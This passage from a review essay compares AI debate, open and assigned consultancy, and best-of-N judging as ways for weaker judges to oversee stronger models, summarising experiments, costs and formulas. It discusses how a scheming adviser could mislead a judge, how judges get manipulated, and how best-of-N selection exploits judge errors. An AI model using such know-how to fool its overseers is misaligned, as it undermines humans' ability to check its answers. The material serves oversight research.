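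Four of the same researchers also worked on *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which presents a protocol with stronger guarantees that replaces the estimates with random checks. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a conclusion, and lists 66 that do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 do not support it, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking one at random. If Alice had listed only 50, a single false entry could have reversed the conclusion. Bob would then object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice would lose.

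If the papers' own claims need splitting in the same way, the chance of catching a false claim falls by a factor of about four with each level. With three levels, it is at least 1 in 64 per run, so 293 runs, each ending in one human judgement, would catch a false claim 99% of the time. Checking everything would take 99³, or 970,299, judgements. Li and colleagues point out that doubly-efficient debate could reduce the human judgements to one, but the models' work would then grow with the full 970,299 steps.

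Which version is cheaper depends on prices and on the depth of the argument. At $2 per human judgement, the 293 judgements for random checks cost $586. At 20 tokens per step and the DeepSeek prices above, writing and reading the full argument costs about $102, so the full argument is cheaper. With a fourth level, random checks are cheaper, because they need 1,177 judgements, or $2,354, while the full argument costs over $10,000. Random checks also use some inference, but too little to change either result. Bob could reduce the human labour further by predicting the judge's answers and submitting only the entries most likely to be false.

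### Whether a second debater is needed

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally capable models, one of which is truthful. They design protocols in which a single adviser proves its answer to the judge. In one, the adviser uses cryptography to commit to every human judgement the answer depends on, and proves that the answer follows from those judgements. The judge then checks a few of them at random.

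This works if the answer is robust, meaning that it would stay the same if a small share of the judgements were wrong. If errors in 5% of the judgements would not change the answer, a dishonest adviser has to falsify more than 5% to change it, and 90 random checks will catch this at least 99% of the time. The method fails when, for example, one bad clause makes a whole contract worthless, because random checks will probably miss that clause. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-adviser protocol can efficiently handle every computation that relies on such judgements.

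A second debater therefore helps most when an argument is fragile, because Bob can point straight to the bad clause. But prover-estimator debate and Li and colleagues' protocol save computation by refusing fragile arguments, although their condition for accepting an argument is somewhat looser than Chen and colleagues' version of robustness. The debaters must then write fragile arguments out in full. A single adviser may do as well as two debaters when the argument is robust, at least where someone can specify the computation exactly, which nobody has done for reading a lease.

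Lechner and colleagues question whether the two models need to compete. In one example, debaters that compete can be wrong in half of rounds, while debaters that cooperate to learn from the judge are wrong at most once. The example is contrived, but it means that a proof about debate does not by itself show that competition is the best use of two models.

### The case for open consultancy

Consultancy is a simpler method in which a single adviser has to persuade the judge but does not have to prove its answer. The adviser is an untrusted model that may try to mislead the judge. In *Open consultancy*, Roger argues that assigned consultancy, the usual baseline in debate papers, is needlessly weak and that researchers should replace it with open consultancy. In both versions, the judge estimates the probability that the adviser's answer is correct, and developers use this estimate as the training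 reward.

In assigned consultancy, the judge's verdict is the final answer. In open consultancy, the adviser learns to pick whichever answer it can defend most convincingly. After training, its choice is the final answer and no judge has to read the argument, so human labour is needed only during training and does not grow with use. Open consultancy is the stronger baseline, and Roger notes that it is close to the ordinary practice of training models on human feedback.

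Roger's argument uses a simple model in which *c*₁ is how convincing the judge finds the best argument for the correct answer, and *c*₂ is how convincing the judge finds the best argument for the incorrect answer. The adviser knows both.

| Convincingness | Assigned consultancy | Open consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| *c*₁ > *c*₂ | Can do better than chance | Always right |
| *c*₁ = *c*₂ | Right half the time | Right only if the adviser wants to be |
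| *c*₁ < *c*₂ | No better than chance | Always wrong |

Even in the first case, the judge in assigned consultancy must know how convincing a correct argument should be. Suppose judges give correct arguments an 80% chance of being right and incorrect ones 60%. A judge who accepts anything above 50% will accept both and be right half the time, while a judge who knows to accept only arguments above 70% will always be right. An open consultant picks the correct answer whichever threshold the judge uses, because 80% is a higher reward than 60%.

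The same model can favour open consultancy over debate. In Roger's first toy case, correct arguments are slightly more convincing on average, but judges' reactions vary a great deal and the adviser cannot predict them. Convincingness follows a normal distribution with mean *ε* for the correct answer and −*ε* for the incorrect one, and both have standard deviation *σ*. If the two reactions are independent, and hearing the arguments together does not change them, the judge of a debate is right with probability

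$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If *ε* is a tenth of *σ*, the judge is right only 55.6% of the time. An open consultant that maximises its expected reward always argues for the correct answer, so it is right every time.

This advantage depends on training, because the adviser has to learn from many noisy verdicts that correct arguments do better on average. A team could also average out the noise by repeating the debate with new judges, but the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would be right only about 87% of the time. Open consultancy takes far less judging if its training serves thousands of questions. For only a few dozen questions, the training may require more judging than the repeated debates.

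In the second toy case, the adviser supports its answer with quotations. The judge reads only Spanish, but the adviser does not know this. If 2% of the texts are in Spanish, a debate gives the right answer on those and on half of the rest, or 51% overall. An open consultant still argues for the correct answer every time, in case the judge can read the quotation.

A third case is questions that take a long calculation. A debater with an assigned answer has little reason to start an honest calculation that may support the other side, while an open consultant can do the calculation first and then choose an answer. For these questions, assigning answers removes one of the main benefits of using a capable model.

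Roger also suggests training a model to predict who would win a debate and using its prediction as the answer. This averages out the judges' noise and keeps the benefit of debaters exposing each other's mistakes, but people can no longer follow how the system reached its decision. He gave a 70% probability that open consultancy, trained with reinforcement learning, would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on the QuALITY reading questions, and 50% on GPQA's science questions with an adviser that reasons before it chooses.

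### Replies from debate researchers

Akbir Khan, who has also run debate experiments, disputed the model of convincingness in a reply to Roger's post. He wrote that an argument has no fixed convincingness, because its effect depends on the judge and the protocol. A non-expert might accept a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and, on another occasion, one that it is irrational. In a debate, the judge sees both arguments and can accept only one. Khan argued that this comparison accounts for much of debate's effect, and that Roger's first toy case leaves it out by assuming that each argument is as convincing alone as beside its rival.

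Khan also saw no reason to assume that correct arguments are more convincing than incorrect ones in consultancy. If incorrect arguments are more convincing, a scheming adviser can mislead the judge every time in open consultancy, but only when it is randomly assigned the wrong answer in assigned consultancy. He expected this to matter most where the judge lacks expertise, the central case for scalable oversight. He agreed that open consultancy is the better baseline where the judge could check the work but has limited time.

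Roger accepted that debate would probably work better than open consultancy for very capable AIs, because the interaction between arguments is often important. But he said only experiments can show when this interaction starts to matter. He also acknowledged that he might have overstated open consultancy's advantage over assigned consultancy. He added that if judges can recognise the questions on which arguments are uninformative, they can decide those by coin toss and use open consultancy for the rest.

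Khan's reply shows that the toy cases cannot predict which method will win, since they assume that the effect debate relies on is absent, but it does not show that the effect is large. To measure it, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared debate with double consultancy, which leaves out the rebuttals. Khan's point applies both to comparing opposing arguments and to exchanging rebuttals, and double consultancy already provides the comparison with less work. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference, and a single critique provided most of the benefit.

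A second reply, from a researcher who had used assigned consultancy in experiments, defended the 50/50 assignment. The researcher wrote that nobody would use it to answer real questions, and that its purpose is to measure how much useful information a protocol gives the judge. It is a deliberate worst case in which the judge gains nothing by deferring to the adviser, so any accuracy above 50% has to come from the arguments.

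Assigning answers also makes effects easier to detect. Suppose a protocol corrects half of the wrong answers that a judge would otherwise accept, and spoils no right ones. Accuracy rises from 50% to 75% with assigned answers, but only from 90% to 95% if the adviser chooses and is usually right. With standard statistical settings, an experimenter needs about 55 questions per method to detect the first difference reliably and about 430 to detect the second. This is a strong reason to start with assigned answers when human judges are expensive.

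The researcher also argued that Roger had compared an open form of consultancy with a closed form of debate. A model trained through debate can reason first, choose the answer it expects to win, and then defend it against the next most likely answer. Roger agreed that debate gains much of the same benefit when it supplies the training reward. He added that assigned consultancy makes sense as a "debugging baseline" for researchers studying how to make debate work, but that those studying how best to use an untrusted expert need to compare debate with the strongest alternative.

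The 50/50 defence therefore justifies assigned consultancy as a measuring tool, but beating assigned consultancy does not show that debate is worth its cost. The fair test of that is to compare open debate with open consultancy, using the same base model and the same number of human verdicts in training. Experimenters should again report results separately for the questions on which the adviser chose the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues ran this comparison without the training Roger had in mind, and found that weak judges caught wrong choices more often in open debate than in open consultancy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose scoring a protocol by how much it favours truthful over deceptive agents. Experimenters could use that score to test the assumption on which Roger and Khan disagree, by measuring whether honesty or deception earns the higher reward under each protocol.

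## Experiments in which a weaker model judges a stronger one

Roger and Khan disagreed about how judges respond to arguments, and only experiments can settle that. Human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a weaker language model instead. They can then run thousands of debates, change one setting and rerun them.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran a large experiment of this kind, making about five million model calls on 128 questions from each of nine question sets. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. These models are now several generations old, so the accuracy figures are mostly of historical interest. The design is still useful because it compares debate with several alternatives on the same questions.

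### How the rival changes the result

Three of the nine question sets have an information gap, because the judge can't see an article that the stronger model can. Five have an ability gap and cover general knowledge, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions and graduate science. The last set has college-level questions about images, which both the judge and the stronger model can see.

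| Rival | Information gap | Ability gap, text only | Ability gap, with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | Debate better | Debate better | Debate better |
| Open consultancy, against open debate | Consultancy better | About equal with the strongest judge, consultancy better with weaker ones | About equal |
| Judge alone, without the article | Debate better, except with the weakest judge | Mixed | No clear difference |
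| Judge alone, with the article | Debate worse | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Kenton and colleagues call assigned consultancy a weak baseline, but a researcher who ran only the comparisons in the first row would conclude that debate works everywhere. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the difference on the image questions is statistically significant.

On tasks with an information gap, giving the judge the article worked best, even for weak judges. Debate on these tasks is therefore worth using only if something prevents the judge from reading the source, such as its length or confidentiality.

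On the text-only ability-gap tasks, the results depended on the judge. Gemma 7B did better alone than with a debate. GPT-3.5 did better with a debate (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1). Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with a debate, but it was judging copies of itself, so there was no ability gap. These results are weak evidence that debate helps, since only one of the four judges showed a significant benefit, and its p-value was modest.

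In open consultancy, the consultant's own answer was right on 88% of the information-gap questions, 84% of the text-only ability-gap questions and 71% of the image questions. Judges mostly agreed with the consultant whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

An invented example shows how this can lower overall accuracy. Suppose judges in consultancy accept 90% of right answers and reject 20% of wrong ones, while judges in debate accept 80% and reject 50%. If the adviser is right 84% of the time, judges are right 78.8% of the time in consultancy and 75.2% in debate, though they would be right 84% of the time if they always accepted the adviser's answer. If the adviser is right only half the time, judges are right 55% of the time in consultancy and 65% in debate. The two methods are equally accurate when the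 adviser is right 75% of the time. A trial with a mostly accurate adviser can therefore favour consultancy even if debate is better at catching errors.

### What those debates cost

A commentator in the newsletter post *AI 72 denying the future* objected that the paper did not discuss compute costs. Estimates by Claude in the post put consultancy at 6 to 8 times the cost of asking the judge directly, debate at 8 to 10 times, the open versions at 7 to 11 times, and giving the judge the article at only 1.2 to 1.5 times. Nobody measured the actual costs. The figures are rough guesses that depend on the length of the article and assume that all the models cost the same, although the debaters were larger than most of the judges.

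They also leave out the drafts. Each debater wrote four versions of every speech, and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the most persuasive, so a three-round debate took 31 calls (24 drafts, six selections and a verdict). The paper describes this selection for debate but not for consultancy, so debate may have had the advantage of more computation.

A debate with fewer model calls would probably have done as well. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect from cutting three rounds to one, and no substantial loss from writing one draft instead of four. Earlier researchers had recommended judging each question twice, with the answers in both orders, because model judges often favour the answer in a particular position. This doubles the number of judge calls, and Kenton and colleagues found that it made no significant difference to average accuracy. A debate with one round, one draft and one verdict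 needs only three model calls.

A member of the research team replied to the newsletter that the estimates covered only inference. If developers use debate to train a model, they can spread the training cost over all its later answers, and would typically ask the trained model only once. But Kenton and colleagues did not train any models, so their experiment does not show what training would cost.

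### Five pairings on code and logic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) uses newer models and a stronger baseline. In each debate, a proposer writes a solution and a critic says whether it agrees. Both then speak for two rounds, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same solution without a critic. All the models see the whole problem, so the judge's only disadvantage is its lower ability.

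The code task has 976 competitive programming problems. The logic task, ARC-AGI-2, has 120 puzzles that require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. The judges were much weaker than the debaters at solving the puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of them alone, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

This setup differs from the original form of debate because the critic is free to agree and the instructions for the code task describe a collaborative review that both participants can win. The experiment therefore tests the value of a second checker that is trying to be accurate, not whether a judge can cope with a skilled liar.

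Elasky and colleagues measure the judge's performance by macro-F1. The F1 score for correct solutions is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where *TP* is the number of correct solutions the judge approves, *FP* the number of wrong solutions it approves, and *FN* the number of correct solutions it rejects. The F1 score for wrong solutions swaps the roles, so that *TP* counts wrong solutions the judge rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 74 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge approves them all, its accuracy is 74%. Its F1 is 0.85 for correct solutions but 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

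Macro-F1 penalises judges for approving everything, which consultancy tends to encourage. But macro-F1 can rise much more than accuracy. On the first pairing in the table below, macro-F1 rose by 14.0 points while the error rate fell by 7.4 points. Macro-F1 can also change when a judge approves fewer solutions without getting better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones. That effect is small here, since a judge who guessed at random but approved as many solutions as the real judge did under each protocol would have gained about one point.

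| Debater and judge | Task | Judge's errors, consultancy | Judge's errors, debate | Critic's own errors | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 19.5% | 12.1% | 10.7% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 19.2% | 8.3% | 9.1% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 30.3% | 19.3% | 21.9% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 18.1% | 16.9% | 20.3% | +1.4 points |
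| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 23.6% | 22.4% | 23.7% | −0.2 points |

The changes on the last two pairings are not statistically significant, although the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about three to five points. On the other three, most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong solutions. The share of all verdicts that approved a wrong solution fell by 7 to 10 points, while rejections of correct solutions changed little. Reducing wrongful approvals matters more in training, because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for a mistake.

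The judge added little. Going by the critic's own error rate, accepting its opinion without a judge would have given results between 1.4 points better and 3.4 points worse than the debate. This would be unsafe with a critic that might be deceptive, and guarding against deception is one reason to have a judge. But these critics had no reason to deceive, so the experiment cannot measure how much protection the judge provides.

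### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at recognising correct solutions than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of repeating it. Both conditions held for the three pairings that gained from debate and failed for the other two.

One of the problems asked for a tree of *n* points whose branch sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted any total of at least *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge reran the problem's examples and one trivial case, then approved the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge wrote a new test, which the program failed, and rejected the program.

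The gpt-oss-20B judge wrongly dismissed a similar objection. A program gave the wrong output when its input was zero, and the critic named that input. The judge replied, incorrectly, that the program had a special rule for zero, and approved the program with 99% confidence. Among the reviewed transcripts in which this judge reached the correct verdict, it did its own checking in 82% of the consultancy transcripts but only 31% of the debate transcripts. The three judges that gained from debate did their own checking in at least 91% of theirs.

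Kenton and colleagues found the same failure in 2024 when they read 12 debates on formal logic that their strongest judge had got wrong. They traced 11 of the errors to the judge's own reasoning, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw.

The proposed condition fits the results, but Elasky and colleagues found it by examining the same five pairings that it explains. Both parts of the condition held or failed together, so we can't tell whether one matters more. The checking rates come from one model, Claude Opus, which read the transcripts and answered a fixed questionnaire, and no person verified a sample. The condition is still worth testing before a larger trial, since a small set of questions with known answers is enough to find out whether the critic outperforms the judge.

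In an earlier experiment, from February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako paired GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B, and found no meaningful improvement from debate over a matched consultancy. The debaters were weaker than in the later experiment, and the format used two proposers instead of a proposer and a critic.

Faulty answer keys can also distort the comparison. In earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges approved 90% of the solutions that the tests marked wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only a solution and no debate. Elasky and colleagues attribute this to faulty tests. One task told programmers to count both the first and last day of a period, but its test expected one day fewer. Both debaters followed the instructions and the judge approved, but the test marked them wrong. An automated review of all 1,140 tasks flagged problems in 57%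 of them.

### A better prompt and a stronger judge

Elasky and colleagues also reran the verdicts on the larger Qwen pairing with a simpler prompt, a stronger judge, or both. The simpler prompt left out instructions such as those to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example independently.

| Judge | Prompt | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
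| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points, not significant |

Debate scored about the same each time, so nearly all the change came from the rival's score. The researchers halved the original advantage by deleting some instructions, at no added expense. They treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. They did not rerun the logic pairings with the simpler prompt, so those gains may be inflated too. However, the simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because more of its verdicts were in a format the software could not read.

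A team that can run Qwen3.5-122B as a critic could use it as the judge instead, so this is another baseline to compare against. As the judge with no critic, Qwen3.5-122B reached at most 0.820, while the smaller judge with a single critique reached 0.846. This suggests that the large model is more useful as a critic, but the uncertainty ranges overlap and the researchers did not test the difference.

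### Two consultants instead of one

Debate uses more computation than consultancy with one consultant, so Elasky and colleagues tried using two. Each wrote and defended its own solution without seeing the other's, and the judge gave a verdict on each. Macro-F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.717 on the larger Qwen pairing, which was not significant (p = 0.24), and fell from 0.694 to 0.638 on the smaller one (p = 0.003).

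These changes, +0.021 and −0.056, are the scores for two consultants minus the scores for one, according to the appendix. The paper's main text cites them as evidence that doubling the computation does not close the gap to debate, and a reader could easily mistake them for the differences between debate and two consultants. On the larger pairing, debate scored 0.833 in the main experiment, about 12 points above the two consultants. On the smaller pairing, there was no gap to close, because debate had no advantage over one consultant.

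The control therefore supports debate on one pairing. Debate used 60,300 tokens per problem there, while two consultants would use about 76,000 if each used as many as the single consultant. Debate thus beat a baseline that used at least as many tokens, which satisfies Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule. But the control tested only one way of giving consultancy more tokens, which was to add a verdict on a second solution. The extra tokens could instead have gone to examining the first solution more closely. A single consultant with the simpler judge prompt also scored 0.774, well above two consultants with the original prompt, without needing the extra tokens.

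Elasky and colleagues ran this control only on code. They did not compare the full debate with an equal-compute baseline for the two logic pairings, which showed the largest falls in error rate.

### One critique for less than a consultancy

A cheaper protocol leaves out the rebuttals, so the judge sees only the solution and one critique. On the three pairings that gained, the judge reached the same verdict as in the full debate on 94% to 99% of problems. The table lists the judge's error rate and the tokens and money spent per problem.

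| Debater and judge | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 19.5% (38,000 tokens, $0.035) | 11.3% (30,600 tokens, $0.021) | 12.1% (60,300 tokens, $0.059) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 19.2% (59,100 tokens, $0.22) | 9.2% (43,400 tokens, $0.13) | 8.3% (89,900 tokens, $0.49) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 30.3% (89,600 tokens, $1.48) | 20.0% (57,200 tokens, $0.76) | 19.3% (107,900 tokens, $1.55) |

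A single critique made the judge more accurate than a full consultancy did, while using fewer tokens and costing 40% to 49% less. This partly makes up for the missing control on the logic pairings, because here consultancy had the larger budget and was still less accurate. The costs exclude writing the original solution, which both methods need.

The comparison lacks an obvious baseline, majority voting by the judge. A verdict from a judge who sees only the solution costs $0.016, $0.06 and $0.43 on the three pairings. The price of a full debate would buy three such verdicts on the Qwen and Claude pairings and eight on the Gemini pairing. The price of a single critique would buy only one or two, too few for a useful vote, so the omission matters mainly for full debate.

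Elasky and colleagues measured only the accuracy of verdicts, so they leave open whether rebuttals would help if developers trained models on the results.

### Scoring the adviser's incentive

All these comparisons ask how often the judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure if the purpose of a protocol is to make honesty pay. They propose the agent score difference, which compares what an adviser earns by arguing for the truth with what it earns by arguing for a falsehood:

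$$ASD = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here *p*<sub>true</sub> is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after an adviser argues for it, and *p*<sub>false</sub> is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after an adviser argues for that one. They come from separate runs, so they need not add up to one. A positive score means the adviser is rewarded more for arguing for the true answer than for the false one. For example, if *p*<sub>true</sub> is 0.8 and *p*<sub>false</sub> is 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29.

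Judge accuracy can fail to reflect this incentive, since a judge with these reactions may be right only half the time in assigned consultancy. Conversely, a judge who believed everything would have been right more than 90% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose its own answers to a sample of school mathematics questions, but the agent score difference would be 0 because the agent would score as well by lying as by telling the truth.

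With this measure, the experimenter also doesn't have to decide how often a consultant is wrong, because they run both the case where it is right and the case where it is wrong, and compare them. When both sides in a debate use the same model and speak at the same time, the judge sees the same transcript in either case, and the measure is equivalent to scoring the judge.

Their demonstration used 100 school mathematics questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The advisers were versions of Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and some of the Claude advisers had a calculator. To avoid infinite logarithms, the published scores use a different formula, equal to twice the difference between the two probabilities, so they range from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format. The judge alone scored 1.24, a single argument without questions 1.23, and assigned consultancy between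 0.28 and 0.37.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that questioning a consultant makes the judge easier to manipulate. They may be right, but the consultants also had a different prompt from the advisers who gave a single argument, and that could explain the result. Debate's lead over the judge alone is small for an experiment with 100 questions and one judge, and debate took several times as many calls. Giving the judge a calculator would have been a cheaper alternative worth testing.

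The agent score difference does not include cost, so an equal-budget trial would have to report the score difference at each budget. Because it is an average, it can hide a rare question on which lying is highly rewarded, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases too. It also relies on models that lie when told to, and a model that chose to deceive might do so more skilfully.

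### What a model judge can and cannot stand in for

Model judges make it easy to isolate the effect of a single change. Elasky and colleagues could replace the judge on all 976 programming problems and leave every speech unchanged. With human judges, they would have needed to recruit new people, since the original judges might remember the problems. Model providers also usually report the tokens used in each call, so researchers can match inference budgets closely.

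Even these records can have gaps, as the gpt-oss figures leave out any hidden reasoning the provider did not return. Elapsed time is even less reliable. Three of the four gpt-oss protocols are recorded as taking 20 minutes, which mostly reflects queues at the provider, and the times for a single critique include the judge's work but not the critic's.

Model judges also have biases that people may not share. Kenton and colleagues noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's debating lower than its general ability would suggest, and suspect that judges favour models from their own family. Elasky and colleagues took both models in every pairing from the same developer. Such models may follow each other's reasoning unusually well, or share blind spots, and either would affect how much a critique helps.

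These comparisons leave out human time, which can change which protocol is cheapest. Kenton and colleagues limited each speech to 150 words, so a three-round debate between two debaters has up to 900 words. A person who reads 240 words a minute would need nearly four minutes to read that, which costs $3.75 at $60 an hour. One round would take 75 seconds and cost $1.25, so the two extra rounds add $2.50 per question, far more than the few cents that a whole debate cost with the larger Qwen pairing. The person would also need time to think, and checking a critic's claim about a program could take much longer than reading the claim.

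A model judge doesn't get tired either, while a person may start to skim or defer to the critic late in the day. If long debates tire people more than short critiques do, an experiment with model judges will overstate how well long debates work with human judges.

A model judge also cannot help to choose the labour mix, such as whether a budget is better spent on lawyers or on crowd workers. These two groups differ in what they know, how fast they read and when they defer to an adviser. Swapping a small model for a large one changes the judge's ability, but no one has shown that the difference between the two models resembles the difference between the two groups.

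## Best-of-N sampling with a judge as the rival

Elasky and colleagues mostly had their protocols assess one solution at a time. A team could instead spend the same money on best-of-N sampling, which means asking the model for more solutions and keeping the one a judge scores highest. The model has to answer with enough randomness for its solutions to differ.

Best-of-N sampling with a judge is a strong rival because it can use any judge and spare inference budget to produce better answers. Nobody has to design an argument, and the model can write all the answers in parallel. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), answers selected by model judges scored 7.8 points higher than a single answer when the judges chose from four samples, and 17.2 points higher when they chose from forty. The average sample did not improve, so the gain came from selection. The final grader was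 a larger model from the same family as one of the judges, so shared preferences may explain part of the gain.

Researchers can estimate the accuracy of many sample sizes from one pool of answers. Suppose a judge has ranked a pool of *N* answers from 1 (worst) to *N* (best), and best-of-*n* draws *n* of them at random with replacement. The probability that it picks the answer ranked *r* is

$$P(r) = \left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

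The first term is the chance that no drawn answer ranks above *r*, and the second subtracts the chance that every drawn answer ranks below it. With a pool of 50 and ten draws, the top answer is selected 18.3% of the time, and one of the top ten is selected 89.3% of the time. Adding up the selection probabilities of the correct answers gives the accuracy of best-of-ten without any more model calls.

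### A ceiling that more samples cannot raise

Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are correct. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, and the team submits a random accepted answer. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 45 correct and 15 wrong ones, so the submitted answer is right 75% of the time, and sampling another thousand answers would not change that percentage.

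Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this case. If the model is right with probability *p*, and the judge accepts a share *τ* of correct answers and *f* of wrong ones, the chance of submitting a correct answer is

$$S_N = \frac{\tau p}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right], \qquad s = \tau p + f(1-p)$$

Here *s* is the chance that the judge accepts a given answer. The fraction is the ceiling, and the bracket is the chance that the judge accepts at least one of the *N* answers. In the example, success is 45% with one sample, 63% with two, 73.1% with four and almost 75% with eight. Yet the chance that at least one of the eight answers is correct is 99.6%.

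The figure for one sample is below the model's own 50% because the formula counts a question as failed if the judge rejects every answer. Iyengar found the same effect with a real coding agent. Filtering a single attempt through a model judge lowered the agent's success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there was no second attempt to fall back on.

A judge that accepted only 10% of wrong answers would raise the ceiling to 90%. One that accepted every correct answer but still accepted 30% of wrong ones would raise it only to 76.9%. Harder questions lower the ceiling. If the model is right 10% of the time, the original judge's ceiling is 25%.

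*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured such ceilings on programming tasks, using ordinary tests as the judge and a stricter set as the truth. Several weaker models could not have matched a single answer from GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. With a penalty for submitting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computation was free. Tasks that take many attempts tend to be hard, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong.

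The judge's error rate also depends on which model it is judging. On one of the same task sets, Iyengar found that the tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. A team that switches to a stronger model therefore has to measure its judge's error rate again. Weaker models still have lower ceilings because they write many more wrong programs.

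### Repeated and better-trained judges

In the worked case, suppose the judge checks each answer three times and accepts it if at least two checks agree. With independent errors, it would accept 97.2% of correct answers and 21.6% of wrong ones, and the ceiling would rise to 81.8%. If the same wrong answers fooled the judge every time, the ceiling would stay at 75%. Repetition can lower the ceiling if it raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers relative to the rate for correct ones.

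Iyengar tested this with verdicts from eight model judges, drawing one at random for each check. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were judged correct by at least six of the eight. Increasing the checks from one to nine changed the success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA's science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, the same increase added 1.2 points with four samples and 4.8 points with 64.

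Repeated judging is also expensive. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 trials, which can itself be wrong.

The money may be better spent on improving the judge's training. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), choosing at random among eight attempts by a coding agent succeeded 57.9% of the time. Choosing with a critic trained only on whether attempts succeeded raised this to 63.6%, and using a critic also trained on detailed rubrics raised it to 73.8%.

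Using an untrained judge to choose among sampled answers can be worse than using no judge. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, asked small models to pick the best of their own eight answers to mathematics questions. Taking the most common of the same eight answers scored 5 to 17 points higher for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but the difference was no longer significant at 7 billion. The smallest model chose the first answer on its list about three-quarters of the time.

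Experimenters should test a judge on the selection task itself. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges were less accurate at picking one verified answer from a set with four to seven flawed alternatives than at comparing it with one alternative at a time.

### When more samples make the answer worse

If a team submits a random accepted answer, drawing more samples moves the chance of success on a question closer to that question's ceiling. If the team submits the highest-scoring answer, true quality can rise and then fall as the number of samples grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a bad answer that the judge greatly overrates. This is judge exploitation, and it can happen without training the model that writes the answers.

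Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in reward models, which learn to predict what people prefer. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller ones on its preferences. The small model's score selected the answer, and the large model's score showed whether the answer was really better. The true score rose at first and then fell. It followed the curve

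$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where *R* is the gain in true score, *d* measures how far selection moves the output from the model's usual answers, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at *d* = *α*/2*β* and disappears at twice that distance. If it peaked at ten samples, for example, it would be gone by about 740. Gao and colleagues chose the curve from data with up to 1,000 samples, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more preference data gave better true scores.

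Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain the fall as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Correct answers may score higher on average while the scores of wrong answers vary more. The average then matters most in a small sample, but the variation matters most in a large one. For normally distributed scores with means *μ* and standard deviations *σ*, the number of samples at which the wrong answers catch up is roughly

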